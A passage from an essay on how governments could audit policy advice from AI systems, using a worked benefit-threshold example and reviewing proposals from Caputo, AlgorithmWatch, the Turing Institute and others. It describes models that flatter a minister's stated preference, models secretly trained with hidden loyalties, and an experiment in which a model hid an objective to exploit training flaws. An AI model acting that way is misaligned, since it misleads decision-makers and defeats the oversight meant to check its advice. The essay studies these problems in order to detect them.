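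Ministers won't read logs, so they need a shorter account of how a model was used. The CRAFT principles of Fourie and colleagues (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) include a disclosure that becomes fuller as the model's role moves from wording to substance. Under these principles, a named person also answers for each decision the model contributed to, and officials check its information against original sources. Fourie and colleagues end their paper by disclosing that a language model helped them collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, wrote the first draft of a table and helped with the final edit.

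In the benefit ministry, the minister would learn from such a note that the employment estimate came from an AI system. The minister would then have good reason to ask how the system arrived at it, but the note would not be evidence that the estimate was wrong. Officials may also misjudge what counts as substance, for example by treating the definition of "income" as mere wording.

AlgorithmWatch asks more of officials. Its draft principles treat an AI output as a first draft that "reflects choices you didn't make" and require officials to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. An official might record that the AI adviser attributed rising claims to low pay, that a second question about health produced different options, and why the briefing kept the first set. Of the proposals for better records, this one has the best chance of catching a slanted framing. But officials can challenge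 only the choices they notice, and one in a hurry could ask the same chatbot to write the justification.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to the record that American courts review. For each AI system an agency relies on, the dossier would describe the system's purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and changes. It would also list the officials responsible for the system and anything the supplier refuses to disclose. An update that substantially changed the system's results or reasoning would require a revised dossier and public notice. Units inside each agency would do the routine audits. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would provide outside checks, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

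If an agency met the audit standards, courts would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable, unless a challenger identified a specific flaw. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". It would give agencies a strong reason to test their systems, but it fits individual decisions better than advice. An auditor can measure whether an update changes the share of disability claims that a system approves. Advice has no approval rate, so a ministry would have to ask the model a fixed set of policy questions before and after each update and compare the answers.

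A dossier also describes how well a system usually performs. An adviser that is right about nine reforms in ten might pass its audit, and a court that deferred to the audit might then look less closely at the one the adviser got wrong. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the judges examined the model and assumptions behind the rule they were reviewing, which protects better against a single bad estimate.

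### Tests of the system

Two British intelligence bodies, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, asked the Alan Turing Institute how analysts should present AI-assisted intelligence to ministers and senior officials. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews, focus groups and a simulated crisis with senior officials. Participants in the simulation trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes, and they wanted other evidence to confirm its findings. By that standard, they should have been wary of the employment estimate, which is a causal claim. Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, while another participant said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

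Hughes and colleagues recommended standard wording for the uncertainty that AI adds, technical annexes for readers who want them, training, and optional expert briefings just before major decisions. They also wanted guidance on when to tell decision-makers that AI had been used. They did not want analysts to label every use, partly because details about a tool might lead ministers to give its output too much weight.

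Their most ambitious proposal was a formal accreditation programme. A system would have to meet minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency, and each organisation would then check whether the system suited a particular problem. Accreditation could keep out a system that leaks secrets or is generally unreliable. The organisation's own check might have caught the employment estimate, but it is hard to repeat for every new question officials ask a chatbot.

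On the day the study came out, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider the findings", according to the government's news story, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. Eleven months later, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British intelligence analysts, published two documents that could have included the new guidance, *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) and *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), but neither mentions AI. Classified guidance may exist, but there is no sign of a public accreditation programme. Training may be lagging too. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, claims that most analysts learn little about what AI outputs represent, though this is a general claim and not a finding about Britain.

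The 2025 standards would still help an auditor because they require analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment, including contradictory evidence that affects a judgement, and to record their methods. A ministry could apply the same rules to a benefit briefing, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

The United States has instead used its purchasing power. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and in December the White House budget office issued guidance on the contract terms. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This could deter suppliers from deliberately slanting a model's advice, but a bias that emerges by accident during training would not break the rule. A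 model that supports whatever the user already thinks, as several did in tests by Pradhan and colleagues, probably would not break it either. The order's main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which also raises the question of whose idea of neutrality the government would enforce.

A more worrying possibility is that someone has secretly trained a model to favour a particular company, government or person (a hidden loyalty). Such a model could behave normally on most subjects, so an ordinary bias test might miss it. Auditors can check whether the advice changes when the suspected beneficiary has something to gain, and search the training data and the model's internal computations for signs of the loyalty.

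In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the team without access to the model's internals or training data failed. The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the training process, not to serve anyone's interests, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about whether auditors can detect hidden loyalties. Still, a ministry that uses a commercial model through the supplier's website has much the same access as the team that failed.

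### Rules for institutions

Rangone and Megale look for ways to cover AI used in rulemaking without amending the EU AI Act. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct, which can apply some of the duties for high-risk systems to other systems and set indicators of whether they work. Rangone and Megale suggest that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organisation of parliaments, could write a code for lawmaking, since it has already published guidelines on AI. A code could also extend the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment to AI used in rulemaking. National laws are another option, but safeguards would then differ between EU countries.

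A voluntary code is most likely to attract the ministries that are already careful. An impact assessment would take place before officials started using the adviser, so it could not catch a bad estimate made later, though it might show that nobody had tested the adviser's forecasts for disabled people or single parents. Rangone and Megale also propose that such systems rely on public datasets, including for training, which would rule out nearly all the leading commercial models.

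AlgorithmWatch proposes comparing AI use across officials, because a reviewer who reads one briefing cannot see that colleagues got the same answer from the same model. Ministers often treat agreement between departments as a sign that advice is sound. If each of $n$ estimates has a typical error of $e$ and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$e_{avg} = e\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

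Suppose three departments each make an estimate with a typical error of 20%. If their errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about 12%. If all three relied on the same model and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is still about 19%, so the second and third estimates add almost no accuracy.

An auditor could compare the three departments' logs and options papers. But economists who went to the same universities also tend to agree, so the auditor would need older papers, or new ones written without AI, to show how much of the similarity came from the model.

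### An audit of the benefit threshold

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit office examines the stricter threshold soon after the minister signs it. The briefing stated that the change would move 16,000 of the 40,000 people losing the benefit into work, and it offered a choice of a small cut in the threshold, a large cut or a freeze.

The auditor starts by recovering the questions put to the AI adviser. According to the log, an official told the adviser that the minister favoured a stricter threshold, then asked for options and for the number of people the stricter threshold would encourage into work. Both the stated preference and the question's wording could have influenced the answer. The log does not record what the minister told the official in person or whether anybody had asked a different chatbot first.

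The auditor then asks the same version of the model the original question 20 times, and asks it 20 more times with the question changed to say that the minister opposes a stricter threshold. The estimates average 16,000 in the first set and 9,000 in the second. Half the difference, 3,500, is how far a stated preference moves the estimate in either direction, much like the ask influence that Pradhan and colleagues measured. The midpoint of 12,500 is not a corrected estimate, because the model may also lean in a way that does not depend on the minister's view. If the supplier has withdrawn the original version, the auditor can test only its successor, which gives weaker evidence about the briefing.

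A second model, from another company, gives an average of 11,000 whichever preference the auditor states. The figure in the briefing therefore depended partly on which model the ministry had bought. If the two models had given the same figure, that would have been only mildly reassuring, because they were probably trained on much of the same text.

The same answers also contain lists of options. The table shows how many of each set of 20 included each option.

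| Option | In the briefing? | First model, minister in favour | First model, minister opposed | Second model, minister in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cut in the threshold | Yes | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Large cut in the threshold | Yes | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| Freeze | Yes | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Training scheme | No | 3 | 16 | 14 |
| Gradual withdrawal of the benefit as income rises | No | 1 | 2 | 15 |

The training scheme almost disappears from the first model's answers when the minister states a preference for a stricter threshold, so stating that preference seems to have deprived the minister of an option. Gradual withdrawal is rare in the first model's answers whichever preference the minister states, and the auditor finds it only by trying the second model. To look for options that both models omit, the auditor would have to ask people who know the benefit, such as caseworkers and claimants.

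Checking the estimate against its source takes longer. The adviser had cited a real study of a similar reform, in which 40% of the people who lost a benefit had a job a year later. Applied to 40,000 people, that gives the 16,000 in the briefing. But the study also followed similar people who kept the benefit, and 15% of them had found jobs too. The estimate should have been

$$(0.40 - 0.15) \times 40{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

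The briefing had counted 6,000 people who would have found work anyway. Asking the model the question again could show that the estimate was unstable, but not why it was wrong. The auditor still cannot be certain that the model derived its figure from this study, and would need a separate search to find relevant studies that the model left out.

The last step is to set a date for scoring the forecast. PHIA expects an intelligence judgement to contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. The ministry could write that, two years after the rule starts, at least 8,000 more people are "likely" to be in work than under the old threshold. On PHIA's scale, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. PHIA also has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how good the evidence and analysis are and how volatile the subject is. A figure taken from one misread study would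 deserve a low rating.

To score the forecast, the ministry needs a comparison group, such as people just on the other side of the threshold. An auditor cannot tell from one result whether "likely" was the right word, but after dozens of forecasts they can check whether about the expected share came true. The score would not show whether a training scheme would have worked better.

The auditor would still not know whether the AI's advice changed the decision. Drafts written before the official used the chatbot might help, and so might interviews with the people who briefed the minister.

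### What governments and researchers have tried

No government seems to have published an audit that reruns the AI advice behind a policy. The nearest examples are reviews of intelligence agencies. In *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, Horsley (2026), the inspector-general who oversees New Zealand's two agencies, summarises his classified review of them. He found that neither had relied on AI outputs for decisions. They used AI for jobs such as sorting large amounts of data for people to analyse. Guidance was scattered across the agencies' document systems, and some records did not explain the risks well, though the agencies were fixing some of the gaps.

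Horsley's review shows that an outsider can inspect secret uses of AI and publish useful findings. But the agencies he reviewed had apparently not used AI advice for decisions, so he had little of it to test. In January 2024, Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (2024) opened a preliminary inquiry on his own initiative into AI use at six agencies. An auditor of AI advice would also need the power to open inquiries without a request, since a ministry has little reason to ask for an investigation of its own briefings.

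| Proposal | Who proposed it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in proportion to the AI's role | Fourie and colleagues | They disclosed their own use; no known government trial |
| Showing how officials challenged the output | AlgorithmWatch | A tentative draft; a Swiss government AI centre already expects officials to be able to justify decisions based on generative AI |
| Model and System Dossier, deference to audit | Caputo | Only on paper, though agencies already publish AI inventories |
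| Accreditation of AI for intelligence assessment | Hughes and colleagues | No public programme |
| Neutrality terms in contracts | US government | Official policy since 2025 |
| Tests for hidden loyalties | AI safety researchers | Laboratory exercises on related problems |
| Code of conduct for AI in rulemaking | Rangone and Megale | Guidelines for parliaments, but no known code for ministries |
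| Comparing AI use across officials | AlgorithmWatch | Only on paper |

### Candour and secrecy

If officials expect their questions to become public, they may stop asking frank ones or use a personal account. Either would make the advice and the records worse. To avoid this, a ministry could seal the logs so that only an auditor, court or inquiry can open them, or release them after a fixed delay. Caputo suggests a similar arrangement for suppliers' trade secrets, where a court and the challengers' experts can see the material but the public cannot.

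Britain already has a committee that examines secret advice in this way. The nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament see highly classified material from bodies that include the Joint Intelligence Organisation, according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). An agency that wants to remove a passage from one of the committee's reports must show how publishing it would do damage. If the committee disagrees and the agency still expects serious damage, the agency's head must argue the case to the committee in person. Asterisks in the published version mark every removal.

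Sealed logs protect the public only if someone independent has the staff and authority to open them. The same committee, however, reported that it had at times been unable to perform its legal functions, because it had acute problems with resources and governance and because intelligence work had spread to departments outside its remit. After Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, there was no committee for more than six months.

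### Cost, delay and box-ticking

The worked audit needs 80 answers from two models, which would cost very little. The main expense is the economist who reads the sources and searches for missing ones, and no ministry could afford that for every briefing. An audit office could examine every decision above a certain cost and a random sample of the rest. In an emergency, it could do the audit after the decision, provided the ministry had kept the logs.

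Caputo admits that his plan works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems, for example because one audit can cover many decisions. He accepts that if the two grow together, the dossier would be one more layer of procedure and his proposal would fail. The worked audit gets only part of this saving, because an auditor can reuse the software for rerunning questions but has to read new sources for every policy.

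Officials may also fill in the paperwork without thinking about the advice. AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes what officials do or only creates records that nobody uses. For individual decisions, Caputo suggests looking for officials who never reject an AI recommendation or who approve cases too quickly to have read them. For advice, the closest equivalent is to compare the adviser's first answer with the final briefing. If they are nearly identical, any record of the official challenging the answer is suspect. Unannounced reruns are harder to satisfy with paperwork because the auditor does the testing.

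### A change of government

Auditing rules may help a government that wants to abuse its power. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that people inside government can learn from consistent, well-documented review what will pass. Honest officials might build a system that checks AI-assisted decisions against fixed criteria. A later government could submit version after version of a harmful measure until the system approved one, then cite the approval as proof that it had followed the rules.

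In the simplest version of his model, the probability that such a government finds at least one abuse that passes review is

$$p = 1 - e^{-(\mu_0 + \eta x s)}$$

where $x$ is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review, $s$ is how standardised the review is, $\eta$ is higher when safeguards are weaker, and $\mu_0$ is the risk that exists without standardised review. With invented values of 0.1 for $\mu_0$ and 2 for $\eta$, the probability is 26% when $x$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.5. It rises to 79% when they are 0.8 and 0.9. Peterson built the formula to express his argument and did not estimate it from data, so it shows how the risk could grow but not how large it is.

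Peterson expects the problem to be smaller where AI only advises. Even so, a minister's staff could rehearse a conversation in private until it looked balanced and then repeat it on the official system. His remedies include limiting who sees feedback from reviews, separating the people who evaluate a measure from those who carry it out, and ensuring that courts or other bodies can reverse abuses quickly. For AI advice, auditors could change their test questions for each audit and keep them secret until it is over.

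Keeping future audit questions secret conflicts somewhat with deference to audit, under which agencies earn lenient treatment by meeting standards they know in advance. Auditors could publish what they are looking for and what they found without revealing the next set of questions. A government could still cut the auditor's budget or appoint a friendlier auditor, which may be easier than learning to fool the audit.
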